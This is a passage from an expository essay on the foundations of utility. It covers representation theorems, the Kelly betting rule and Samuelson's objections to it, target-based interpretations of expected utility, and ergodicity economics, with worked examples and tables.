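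Another reply is that a person's utilities are fixed by their role in making sense of that person. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) examines a theory of this kind by the philosopher David Lewis. In his example, we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes and wants. Lewis looks for states that do roughly what we ordinarily expect of beliefs and desires. We expect beliefs to respond to the evidence of the senses, and beliefs and desires together to lead to choices roughly as expected utility theory describes.

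Lewis held that many very different sets of beliefs and desires would fit all of Karl's evidence and choices, so he added limits on what people can believe and want. Such a limit might exclude someone who, for no reason, values money four times as much whenever a coin lands tails. Savage's theorem seems to make these limits unnecessary, but Elliott argues that Lewis was right and that the conflict is only apparent, because theorems like Savage's represent choices in a problematic way. If we see Karl put a coin on a counter, we can't tell which outcome he expects in each of Savage's states unless we already know something about his beliefs.

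Lewis's theory therefore gives utility a real basis without reducing it to Karl's choices. It even allows for cases like Holmes's. For Lewis, a state counts as a certain desire because of what it typically causes, though it may cause something else in an unusual person. After the blow, Holmes could be in the state that typically makes people endanger Irene Adler, even though it doesn't have that effect on him.

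The most direct reply is that preferences are all there is to know. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who says that attributing probabilities and utilities is "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, the four columns of the table describe the same person equally well. This is consistent, and it suits an economist who only wants to summarise choices. But someone who believes that heads has an 80% chance will presumably be more surprised by tails than someone who thinks the coin is fair. If we treat these two people as the same, we have to ignore that difference or explain it without mentioning belief.

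### Starting from values instead of preferences

A realist still needs some reason to think that people should maximise expected utility. Pettigrew offers one in his argument from accurate estimates, which draws on Bruno de Finetti. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, he supports it by comparing utility to wine. Someone who wants only wine should choose the bottle they estimate to contain more, and people should likewise prefer the option whose utility they estimate to be higher. The argument makes sense only if utility is already a definite quantity to estimate, so anyone who defines utility by preference cannot use it.

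Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also starts from probabilities and values, and derives the ranking of options from three principles.

1. Dominance: one option is better than another if it leads to a better outcome in every state.
2. Swapping: two options are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes in equally probable states. A prize on heads is as good as the same prize on tails.
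3. Trade-offs: two options are equally good if one is better by some amount in some states, worse by the same amount in equally probable states, and no different elsewhere.

Suppose a gamble on a fair coin yields 3 units of value on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative is 1 unit for certain. Neither option dominates the other, since the gamble is better on heads and worse on tails. Now move 1.5 units from heads to tails. By the trade-off principle, the result is as good as the original gamble, and it gives 1.5 units however the coin lands. By dominance, that is better than a certain 1 unit, so the original gamble is too.

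We never calculated an expected value, but 1.5 is the gamble's mean. Easwaran shows that if probabilities and values are numbers, repeating such steps gives the same ranking as expected utility theory for all options with finite expected values. He also proves that, under some conditions on the probabilities, the principles never lead to contradictory rankings. They can also rank some options that expected utility theory can't. For example, a game that always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble is better by dominance, although both have infinite expected value.

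On Easwaran's approach, maximising expected utility is a requirement that people can fail to meet. We can therefore say that Jones made a mistake with the whisky, because his preference doesn't match his own values.

The trade-off principle is the most disputable of the three. Rhoda, with r(p) = p² and utility measured in these units, would value the coin toss at 0.75, not 1.5, so she would take the certain 1 unit. She would deny that a gain on tails makes up for an equal loss on heads regardless of how good the two outcomes were to begin with. Easwaran's principles show exactly where she disagrees, but they don't refute her. He suggests that modifying the trade-off principle could allow for attitudes like hers without rebuilding the rest of the theory.

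Easwaran's theory also depends on facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and he doesn't say what makes such facts true. He concedes that looking for an answer might lead back to a representation theorem. The theory therefore shows how preferences could follow from values, but not how to find out what someone's values are.

### Evidence other than choices

Meacham and Weisberg recommend treating belief and utility as theoretical concepts that begin in everyday psychology, and leaving further research to make them precise. Their examples of evidence mostly concern belief. Nobody hesitates over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is one takes longer, presumably because the two beliefs are close in strength. People also notice by introspection that some differences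 in their confidence are larger than others.

A realist could look for the same kinds of evidence about utility. People take longer to choose between two similar holidays than between a holiday and a broken leg. They can say which of two improvements matters more to them, and they may be more disappointed to lose something they valued more. None of these tests is reliable alone, since people misjudge themselves and may hesitate for other reasons. But if several gave roughly the same gaps between outcomes, and those gaps matched the ones inferred from gambles, a realist would have good reason to think the utility function measures how much the person values things.

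The theorem would then be useful for measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. We can read the temperature from a thermometer's mercury column because we have other reasons to believe that mercury expands steadily as it warms, which the column alone can't establish. Similarly, to read someone's values from their gambles, we need other reasons to believe they choose by averaging those values. We lack such reasons for Bob, whose utility of 0.7 for $50 partly reflects his caution.

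## The view that the quantity is growth or a chance of success, not utility

Some gamblers, engineers and economists agree that a good rule can maximise an expectation, but they think the quantity being averaged is something outside the mind, either the rate at which money grows or the chance that a plan succeeds. They see no reason to call it a utility. Realists, by contrast, expect a utility function to measure something in a person's mind.

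### The Kelly rule

The standard example is John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which came from Bell Labs. Kelly wanted a new meaning for the rate at which a noisy line transmits information. He considered scoring the line's errors with von Neumann's utility theory, but found it too general to reveal anything about communication. Instead, he imagined a gambler who receives tips about baseball results over a noisy wire and can still bet on the games at even money.

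Suppose the tips are right 80% of the time, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each one. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Someone who starts with V₀ and wins W of n rounds therefore ends with

Vₙ = V₀(1 + f)^W (1 − f)^(n − W).

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the growth per round:

(1/n) ln(Vₙ/V₀) = (W/n) ln(1 + f) + (1 − W/n) ln(1 − f).

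By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/n settles at 0.8 over a long run of independent rounds. With probability 1, growth therefore settles at

g(f) = 0.8 ln(1 + f) + 0.2 ln(1 − f),

which is also the expected logarithm of the multiple in a single round. The best stake is where the slope of g is zero:

0.8/(1 + f) = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.6.

The gambler should stake 60% of their wealth each time. The expected log growth is then 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 per round, so wealth typically grows by about 21% each round. For any chance of winning p above one half, the same steps give a stake of 2p − 1. With logarithms to base 2, the 0.193 becomes 0.278, exactly the number of bits of information each tip carries.

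| Stake | Mean multiple per round | Expected log growth per round | £100 after 8 wins and 2 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.12 | 0.101 | £275 |
| 60% | 1.36 | 0.193 | £687 |
| 95% | 1.57 | −0.065 | £52 |
| 100% | 1.60 | minus infinity | £0 |

The mean multiple keeps rising with the stake, so someone who wants the highest mean should bet everything every time. But a single loss then ruins them, so they have an 11% chance of surviving ten rounds and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. The mean stays high only because the few survivors are extremely rich. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* gives an example with a 2/3 chance of winning each day for 20 days. Staking everything each day multiplies the expected fortune by 315 but leaves the gambler with nothing in 99.97% of cases.

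Kelly denied that the logarithm describes anyone's feelings about money. The gambler maximises its expectation, he wrote, for a reason that has nothing to do with "the value function which he attached to his money". The logarithm matters because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He then supposed that the gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. Now the dollars themselves add up, so he should maximise his expected dollars and stake the whole dollar each week. His attitude to money hasn't changed, only the way his bets combine. (The physicist Ole Peters later built a general theory on this dependence.)

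Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He assumed that his gambler wanted the highest rate of growth.

### What the rule achieves in the long run

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet a fixed fraction of their capital. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman allowed the other gamblers any strategy, including ones that change with past results, and proved that Kelly's rule is best in the long run by several standards.

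One way to compare strategies is by how quickly they reach a target fortune. As the target grows, the expected number of rounds becomes at least as low under the Kelly rule as under any other strategy. With a growth rate of 0.193, the Kelly rule takes about 48 rounds to turn £100 into £1 million, while staking 20% each time takes about 91. Breiman also compared the size of the fortunes. The ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's always settles at a finite limit, which is zero unless the rival's strategy comes close to Kelly's in the long run.

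Breiman worked out the highest possible chance of reaching a given sum within a given number of tosses of a coin biased in the gambler's favour. In a short game, the Kelly rule doesn't always achieve it. Suppose a debtor has £25 and three rounds in which to reach £100, with the same 0.8 chance of winning each round. Staking everything twice and then stopping succeeds with probability 0.64. Under the Kelly rule the debtor would have to win all three rounds, ending with £102.40, which has a probability of only 0.512. But Breiman proved that this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the target. A debtor with plenty of time could therefore ignore the deadline and maximise growth, with almost no loss in the chance of paying.

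*A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) considers a gambler who makes a limited number of bets and wants the best chance of achieving some average rate of return. The paper finds that the best stakes have the same form as those of a person who maximises expected utility and would risk the same proportion of their wealth however rich they were. The target rate replaces that person's taste for risk in the calculation, but the gambler still has to choose the target.

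### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson agreed that, over a long enough sequence of bets, a person who maximises the geometric mean is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone with an essentially different strategy. But he denied that this makes the rule the best one for any finite number of bets, or even a good approximation to the best.

His counterexample uses utilities that are powers of wealth. If someone's utility is the square root of their final wealth and the chance of winning is still 0.8, their best stake is 15/17 of their wealth, about 88%, whether they have one round left or a thousand. Each round at that stake multiplies their expected utility by 1.166, while the Kelly stake multiplies it by 1.138. After 100 rounds, the Kelly rule gives them about 9% of the expected utility they could have had, and after 200 rounds less than 1%. A more cautious person, whose utility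 is minus one divided by wealth, should stake only a third of their wealth. Both people will almost certainly end up poorer than the Kelly gambler if they play for long enough, even though each is maximising their own expected utility.

Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* that the sizes of the gains and losses matter as well as the probability of a gain. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he again conceded that someone who maximises the mean logarithm will beat him with a probability that approaches certainty, but he declined to do the same because he was betting to suit his own taste for risk.

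William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, considers these points theoretically correct but still recommends the rule for many practical purposes. He ran 1,000 simulations of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. The Kelly gambler's fortune grew more than a hundredfold in 166 of the runs. It failed to grow in 130, and in the worst run $1,000 shrank to $18. Ziemba also cites the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it "an unobjectionable use of language" to say that the portfolio with the higher expected logarithm does better in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay may have no reason to choose that portfolio.

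Samuelson's argument assumes expected utility. A defender of growth could reject that assumption, but would then need some other reason for wanting the highest growth rate.

### Does every argument for the rule assume logarithmic utility?

SimonM and Abram Demski argued on the online forum LessWrong about whether such a reason exists. SimonM said that the Kelly rule is about repeated bets, not logarithmic utility, and later softened "not" to "not just". SimonM agreed that the rule maximises the expected logarithm of money, but found it more useful to describe the rule in terms of repeated bets, because few people know their utility function, whereas most know that they want to keep betting without risking ruin. Demski replied that any sound argument for the rule must imply, at some point, that the person's utility is roughly logarithmic in money.

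Demski showed with a calculation that repetition alone doesn't support the rule. If the rounds are independent, the mean of the product of their multiples is the product of the multiples' means. Someone who wants the highest mean wealth after a thousand rounds should therefore maximise the mean in every round, by staking everything each time. Most people find this absurd. Demski concluded that they don't want to maximise their mean wealth, and so have no reason to maximise it in a single round either.

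SimonM's side has a better argument based on typical results. After many rounds, the logarithm of wealth is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and its median is close to its mean. Taking a logarithm doesn't change which result is in the middle, so the median fortune is roughly V₀e^(ng), and the strategy with the highest g has the highest median. This argument doesn't mention utility. It also can't be relying implicitly on logarithmic utility, because ranking options by their medians isn't equivalent to ranking them by the expectation of a fixed function. Demski's claim is therefore too strong if we read it as a claim about premises.

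Demski argues more convincingly that the median is a poor guide to risk. Someone who maximises it would give up a certain £110 for a 51% chance of £111 and a 49% chance of ruin. If people reject the median in cases like this, they can't rely on it to justify the Kelly rule. Other quantiles have different faults. Suppose we judge each option by the result it has a 98% chance of matching or beating. If every option carries an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, they all look equally bad, however much they differ otherwise.

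A strategy that was best at every quantile would avoid these faults, and anyone who prefers more money to less would choose it. The Kelly rule comes close, because it eventually does best at any particular quantile, though this may take a long time. In about 1% of 100-round runs, the gambler wins 70 rounds or fewer. With exactly 70 wins, the Kelly stake multiplies wealth by about 220, while staking a third multiplies it by about 2,900. After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly gambler is ahead even at this quantile. The Kelly rule never catches up at the very top of the distribution, because someone who wins every round always does better by staking everything. To a person who maximises mean wealth, this tiny chance outweighs all the others.

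Demski allowed one exception, for people who care about being richer than their rivals. A theorem by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, which Ferguson proves, makes this idea precise. Two players each start with a dollar, which they may exchange for any fair gamble that can't leave them in debt. They then bet on the same favourable game, and the richer player wins. One optimal strategy, which no opponent can beat more than half the time, is to swap the dollar for a random sum spread evenly between $0 and $2 and then make the Kelly bet.

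The preliminary gamble is essential. Without it, a player who stakes everything each round is ahead of the Kelly gambler after one round with probability 0.8, given our 0.8 chance of winning, and their chance of being ahead stays above a half until the fourth round. The players must also bet on the same event. Ferguson shows that if they bet on separate games with a 0.75 chance of winning, a player who skips the preliminary gamble and stakes the whole dollar beats the Bell–Cover strategy with probability 9/16.

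"Likely to end up ahead" is also not a general way to rank options. Suppose three tickets are equally likely to be drawn, and three options pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | £300 | £100 | £200 |
| Option Y | £200 | £300 | £100 |
| Option Z | £100 | £200 | £300 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two tickets out of three. The comparison is circular, so it doesn't produce an ordering. The Kelly rule avoids such circles only in the long run, where it beats every essentially different strategy.

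Demski came to think that the arguments were weaker than expected, but that the Kelly rule was still a decent rule of thumb, because other evidence suggests that people's utility is roughly logarithmic. SimonM answered that the arguments were meant to help people who don't know their own utility function think about what they want, and were never intended as proofs.

### Logarithmic utility from later aims

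There is also a middle position, on which the logarithm does measure the utility of present wealth, but people value present wealth for what they can do with it later. *Why Bet Kelly?* describes someone who wants money to save lives. Each pound saves the same number of lives up to some limit, beyond which extra money is useless. The person can make a series of favourable bets before spending the money.

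We can find the value of their present wealth by backward induction, working back from the point where no bets are left. Suppose the limit is £100, each useful pound is worth 1, and the chance of winning an even-money bet is again 0.8. With no bets left, £50 is worth 50. With one bet left, they can stake all of it for an 80% chance of £100, so £50 is worth 80. With two bets left, £25 is worth 64, because staking it all gives an 80% chance of £50, which will then be worth 80. Continuing in this way gives the table below.

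| Bets still to come | Value of £25 | Value of £50 | Value of £75 | Value of £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 89.6 | 96 | 100 |

With three bets to come, the first £25 is worth 64 and the last £25 only 4. The values rise steeply at first and then level off, as a logarithm does. Each pound of the first £100 will save the same number of lives in the end, so the curve comes from the opportunity to bet. *Why Bet Kelly?* finds a similar shape for many final aims if the series of bets is long and the advantage is modest.

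The resemblance is only approximate. Here, having nothing is worth 0 rather than minus infinity, and money above £100 adds nothing, so the best stakes can differ from Kelly's. With £75 and three bets left, the Kelly stake is £45, but this person shouldn't stake more than £25, since they can't use more than £100. Samuelson had noticed the same pattern: when utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero, the best strategy is usually riskier than Kelly's for the poor and safer for the rich.

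Other final aims don't lead to anything like a logarithm. The economist Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that some utility functions keep their shape however many bets are still to come. With the square root, for example, each extra round multiplies the value of present wealth by 1.166, but that value remains proportional to the square root of wealth. Demski had once expected instead that a long series of bets would push almost any cautious person's utility for present wealth towards a logarithm.

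One final aim fits the logarithm closely. Suppose someone wants to reach £1 million as soon as possible, and minds each round of waiting equally. With the Kelly stake, the wait from a fortune of £w is about

(ln 1,000,000 − ln w) / 0.193

rounds. Making present wealth ten times larger saves about 12 rounds, whether it goes from £100 to £1,000 or from £1,000 to £10,000. For this person, the logarithm of wealth measures time saved. It is objective in that anyone could calculate it from the odds, but it matters to them only because they want the million and dislike waiting.

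### The geometric mean as the real quantity

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant wants to drop the logarithm. In his view, the Kelly gambler maximises the geometric mean of wealth, and the expected logarithm appears only because mathematicians are more used to adding than multiplying. He points out that the geometric mean of several dollar amounts is also a dollar amount, whereas it is hard to say what the logarithm of a dollar would be.

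Starting from £100, one Kelly bet leads to £160 with probability 0.8 and £40 with probability 0.2. The geometric mean is about £121, and the expected logarithm is about 4.80. If we count in pence, the geometric mean is about 12,100, which is the same amount of money, but the expected logarithm is about 9.40, which is as hard to interpret as 4.80. Garrabrant is right that the geometric mean is the more natural number to report, although the two rank options identically.

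But every average that transforms the amounts, takes their mean and then reverses the transformation gives an answer in pounds, so having a sensible unit doesn't make the geometric mean special. For the same bet, the average based on square roots is about £130 and the harmonic mean is exactly £100, so someone who used the harmonic mean would see no advantage in making the bet. We need a further reason to prefer £121, such as the fact that repeated stakes multiply.

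Garrabrant finds the same pattern in other subjects. Nash bargaining, a method for settling what several people should agree on, selects the agreement that maximises the product of their utilities. This is the same as maximising the geometric mean of their utilities for someone who doesn't know which of the people they are. The numbers being multiplied are already utilities, so the geometric mean can't replace utility in general.

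### The chance of meeting an uncertain target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that the lottery does at least as well as a second, independent one, which can be thought of as an uncertain target. This reading is objective too, and it covers utility functions that have nothing to do with growth.

Suppose a utility function u of money never falls as the amount rises, and has both a lowest and a highest value. We can choose its zero and unit so that it runs from 0 to 1. It then has the form of a cumulative probability, so we can imagine a target T for which the chance that T is at most x equals u(x). (If u jumps at some amount, we need a convention about the value there.) Let X be the uncertain result of an option, with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and let T be independent of X. Then

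P(T ≤ X) = p₁P(T ≤ x₁) + p₂P(T ≤ x₂) + …

= p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … = E[u(X)].

The chance of meeting the target is the expected utility. For example, suppose a bill will be more than £50 and at most £200, with a 57% chance of being no more than £110. A coin toss for £50 or £200 then covers the bill with probability 0.5, and a certain £110 covers it with probability 0.57. Rescaling the logarithm to run from 0 at £50 to 1 at £200 gives the same two numbers as expected utilities. A bill that matches this utility at every amount in the range is as likely to fall between £50 and £100 as between £100 and £200. The debtor who needs exactly £100 is the special case in which the target is certain. But no target matches the logarithm over all positive amounts, because the logarithm has no upper or lower bound and so can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

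Some firms have a real target of this kind. The economist Karl Borch observed in 1968 that an insurer that ranks prospects by its chance of survival also maximises an expected utility.

*Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) studies the rule of maximising the chance of doing at least as well as a benchmark. Expected utility is the special case in which the benchmark is independent of the options. Suppose a fund manager must do at least as well as an index that pays £200 on heads and £50 on tails. A fund with the same payoffs as the index always succeeds, but one that pays £50 on heads and £200 on tails succeeds only on tails. Both funds give equal chances of £50 and £200, so they have the same expected utility under any fixed function of money, and no such function can explain why the manager prefers the first.

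The translation is also less general when outcomes have several attributes. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility function of several attributes can't always be written as a cumulative probability, or even as a more flexible target-based utility. Suppose either a car or a bus pass would get someone to work, and having both is no better than having one. If success meant meeting a separate target for each, the second item would have to add at least as much utility for someone who already had the first as for someone who had neither, but in this case it adds nothing for someone who already has the first.

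When only money is at stake, we can't tell from people's choices whether they have a utility function or a target. Savage's axioms imply that a person should maximise expected utility. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that the axioms equally imply that the person should maximise the chance of meeting an uncertain target. They recommend the language of targets as an alternative for decision makers. A manager may find it easier to say how likely a given profit is to be enough than how much utility it has.

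The probability distribution of the target remains subjective. If the bill is real, the distribution is a belief about the world that the person can improve by asking the creditor, but without a bill it only restates the person's tastes. Alice, who will take a guaranteed $50 because a bus ticket costs exactly that much, has a real target, and it will change if the fare goes up. Bob also takes the $50, and finds it exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of $100. We can describe him as having a target with a 0.7 chance of being at most $50, but he isn't trying to pay for anything. The 0.7 comes from his caution, and no fact about prices or debts could show that it is wrong.

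## Ergodicity economics: a transformation set by how wealth changes

Kelly's gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth if he can reinvest his winnings, and his expected dollars if he can't. Ole Peters and his colleagues have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this difference. They assume that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time, and they use the way wealth changes, rather than people's attitudes to money, to work out which function of wealth to average.

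Ergodicity economics takes its name from a term in physics. In Peters's sense, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value, an average over all possible outcomes, equals its average over a very long time for one person. Ergodicity economists look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic.

### A coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, illustrate the idea with a fair coin that multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The mean multiple is 1.05, so mean wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Heads and tails are about equally common over a long run, so a typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round. The table follows a player who starts with £100.

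| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £163 | £59 | 38% |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | £1.5 × 10²³ | almost nothing | about 1 in 7,000 |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from players who threw at least 71 heads, which only about one in 62,000 manages. A huge group that pooled its winnings would receive the mean. A single player has nobody to pool with, and Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that the mean is the wrong guide for that player. (The coin is bad only because the player must stake everything. The Kelly rule would stake a quarter of the player's wealth each time, and typical wealth would then grow by about 0.6% a round.)

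### Deriving the line and the logarithm

For someone with £100, one toss is a gain of £50 or a loss of £40. Those amounts and their probabilities don't determine how later tosses work. The stakes might stay proportional to the player's wealth, as above, or every toss might add £50 or take away £40 regardless of wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann call the first version multiplicative and the second additive.

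In both cases we want an increasing function v of wealth whose change over one round has the same distribution at every level of wealth. If the rounds are independent, the total change in v over T rounds is the sum of T independent changes with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average change per round converges to its expected value as T grows. The gamble with the highest expected change in v therefore also gives the highest growth over time.

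If each round adds a random amount D, then v(x + D) − v(x) must not depend on x. A continuous function that rises equally for equal steps, wherever they start, is a straight line, so we can use wealth itself. The expected change in the fixed-amount game is

½ × 50 − ½ × 40 = £5,

and over a long run the player's average gain does settle at £5 a round.

If each round multiplies wealth by a random factor R, then v(xR) − v(x) must not depend on x. Multiplying wealth by R adds ln R to its logarithm, so in terms of ln x the game is additive, and v must be a straight line in ln x. For the coin, the expected change is

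½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.053,

which is the 5% loss per round.

Both criteria are old. Peters and Gell-Mann credit the first to Christiaan Huygens and the second to Pierre-Simon Laplace, but think neither man saw his criterion's connection with time. They write that with the new derivation "we have no need for the concept of utility".

They consider multiplicative change usually more realistic. In an additive model, a millionaire and a penniless person are equally likely to gain $10,000, and our player with £100 would owe £20 after three tails in a row. They also set aside gambles with nothing after them, such as a coin bet after which the player dies, saying their methods offer little insight into them.

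### The general mapping to expected utility

Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the method beyond these two cases. They prefer one wealth process to another if, after a long enough wait, it is ahead with a probability as close to 1 as we like. Maximising growth in this sense is the same as maximising expected utility under three conditions:

1. Some increasing function v of wealth has a long-run average rate of change.
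2. That average equals the expected rate of change of v.
3. The person's utility function is v, apart from its zero and unit.

Peters and Adamou prove that for any utility function with a sufficiently smooth inverse, wealth can change in a way that makes maximising expected utility growth-optimal. For Cramer's square-root utility, the square root of wealth must move up or down in steps of fixed size. With steps of 1, someone with £100 moves to £121 or £81, because the square root of their wealth goes from 10 to 11 or 9. Someone with £10,000 moves to £10,201 or £9,801. The second person has 100 times as much money, and their swings are about 10 times as large. In an additive game both people's swings would be the same size, and in a multiplicative game the richer person's would be 100 times as large.

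A utility function that economists call risk-seeking, such as an exponential that gets steeper with wealth, can also be growth-optimal if random swings in wealth shrink fast enough as people get richer. A fortune is then hard to lose once gained, so it is worth taking risks to reach it.

Going from wealth to the function is harder. Suppose that over a short time dt, wealth x drifts by a(x)dt and also receives a random shock whose size is proportional to b(x). The slope of v must be proportional to 1/b(x), so that a shock of typical size changes v equally at every level of wealth. If b is constant, v is a straight line. If b is proportional to x, v is the logarithm. But the drift must fit as well. A suitable v exists only if

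a(x) = b(x)(k + b′(x)/2)

for some constant k, where b′ is the slope of b.

Ordinary circumstances can fail this test. Suppose a saver's income brings shocks of a fixed size and their savings earn interest. Because the shock size, b, is constant, the condition requires a constant drift, but interest makes the drift grow with wealth. No function of this saver's wealth has steady changes in the required sense, so the mapping doesn't give them a utility function.

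### Is this expected utility under another name?

As long as wealth changes in one fixed way, the growth rule maximises the expected value of a fixed function. In a multiplicative game, it leads to the same choices as expected utility theory with a logarithmic utility. The two differ when the way wealth changes is altered. A player with £100 who accepts one toss will have £150 or £60 afterwards in either version of the game.

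| How later rounds work | Function | Expected change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amounts | Wealth | +£5 | Play |
| Fixed percentages | Logarithm of wealth | −0.053 | Refuse |

No single function of wealth after the toss can recommend both choices. Peters and Adamou accept this and say that the same person will value the same gamble differently if the way it is repeated changes. They say this would count as irrational under expected utility theory because the theory leaves out the dynamics.

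Supporters of the programme disagree on what to call the function. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, follows von Neumann and Morgenstern in using "utility" for whatever variable has an expectation worth maximising, so the logarithm is a player's utility when wealth changes multiplicatively. Abramowitz holds that we can't say whether a player should take a single flip of the coin until we know what will happen to their wealth afterwards. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, writes f instead of u, because the function doesn't describe a person's attitude to risk. On this view, a growth maximiser with a logarithmic f only wants their money to grow and isn't being cautious.

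Peters and Hulme, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, go further and argue that expected utility theory is self-defeating. In their example, an investor can borrow to buy a risky asset with a drift of 0.05 and a volatility of 0.2 per period. Typical wealth grows fastest if the investor holds 1.25 times their wealth in the asset. But an investor whose utility from wealth x is x^0.75, which is only slightly curved, maximises expected utility by holding 5 times their wealth. Their mean wealth then grows quickly, while their typical wealth shrinks by about 22% per period. Since more wealth always means more utility, Peters and Hulme conclude that this investor is bound to lose the utility they are trying to maximise.

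The arithmetic is right, but Samuelson's reply to defenders of the Kelly rule also applies here. Under the investor's own utility function, a small chance of an enormous gain makes up for the typical loss at any finite date, even though the mean is non-ergodic.

### Does the rule break the independence axiom?

In March 2026 a user called Ihor published *On The Independence Axiom* on LessWrong, arguing that people should abandon the axiom and that ergodicity economics shows how. According to Ihor, when two options A and B are each mixed with the same third option C, the growth rule applies to the whole process, including C. A might rank higher under the logarithm if C makes the process multiplicative, while B might rank higher under the straight line if C makes it additive. Ihor thinks this does no harm, because someone who plans for growth over a whole life and sticks to the plan is making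 a resolute choice and can't be led into a series of losing trades.

One commenter objected that only the person's actions change, not their preferences. They always want the highest expected logarithm of final wealth, which satisfies independence, and different games call for different ways of getting it. Ihor replied that the two aims come apart in additive games. The toss for £50 or −£40 shows how. Judged on one toss, someone with wealth W who maximises the expected logarithm accepts only if

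(W + 50)(W − 40) > W²,

which means only if they have more than £200. The growth rule for additive games accepts at any level of wealth. The commenter answered that the two nearly agree when bets are small compared with wealth, and that when bets are large, the logarithm gives better advice. Ihor is right that the rules differ. But the disagreement is over players like the one with £100, whom three tails would put in debt, and there the straight line is hard to defend.

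Another commenter argued that the rule breaks completeness instead, because it can't compare an additive process with a multiplicative one. No single function suits both. Ihor answered that we can use a different function for each, but that gives one growth rate in pounds and another in percent, and we still need a way to compare them. Peters and Adamou's criterion of being ahead after a long enough wait provides one, but it ranks £100 that grows by 0.001% a round above an income of £1 million a round, even though the £100 would need about 2.4 million rounds to catch up.

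The criterion cannot rank some mixtures. Suppose one coin toss decides whether your savings will grow by 10% a year for ever or not at all, and the alternative is a certain 4% a year. However long we wait, the gamble is ahead with a probability of only one half, so neither option wins. Peters and Adamou rule out such cases by requiring the long-run growth rate to equal its expected value. But the independence axiom is about mixtures like this one, which chance settles once and for all, so we have to extend the growth rule to them before we can say whether it obeys the axiom. It does if we average the possible growth rates, but not if we take the lowest. Ihor assumes an extension in which C determines the function for the whole mixture, but never sets one out.

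The appeal to resolute choice also has a gap. A commenter pointed out that people who obey independence also stick to their plans if they plan consistently. Ihor would need a case in which someone who reconsidered midway would want to abandon the growth plan. Kelly's gambler wouldn't want to, because recalculating the best stake after any number of rounds gives the same fraction of current wealth.

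Others in the discussion described the outcomes in more detail. If an outcome is a long-run growth rate, or a sum of money together with the process that produced it, a single function may be enough. Ihor replies with the usual objection to redescription, that the axiom then rules nothing out. The objection is weaker here because anyone can check whether winnings compound, and once we know, the formula fixes the value of every new gamble of that kind. The formula is less useful to people who don't know. One commenter asked how the rule helps someone who can't yet say whether their future bets will add or multiply, and Lawson admits to assuming that people know exactly how their wealth will change.

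Lawson tries to list the axioms that the growth rule requires for ranking whole wealth processes. They include completeness, transitivity, versions of continuity and independence, a preference for more money, and an "ergodicity" axiom, which says that people rank processes by the long-run growth rate of some function f. Lawson sketches a proof that such people maximise the expected value of f, and that f is the function whose expected growth equals its long-run growth. The ergodicity axiom assumes much of this conclusion. The independence axiom also differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because mixing two processes here means splitting money between them, as in a portfolio, rather than choosing one at random.

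With mixtures of that kind, the axioms conflict when wealth compounds. Take three accounts that pay 3%, 2% and 1% a year. Lawson's continuity axiom requires some split between the 3% and 1% accounts to rank below the 2% account. But if we put £1 in the 3% account and £99 in the 1% account and wait long enough, nearly all the money will be in the 3% account. Every split therefore has a long-run growth rate of 3%, so none ranks below the 2% account.

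### Payments with uncertain dates

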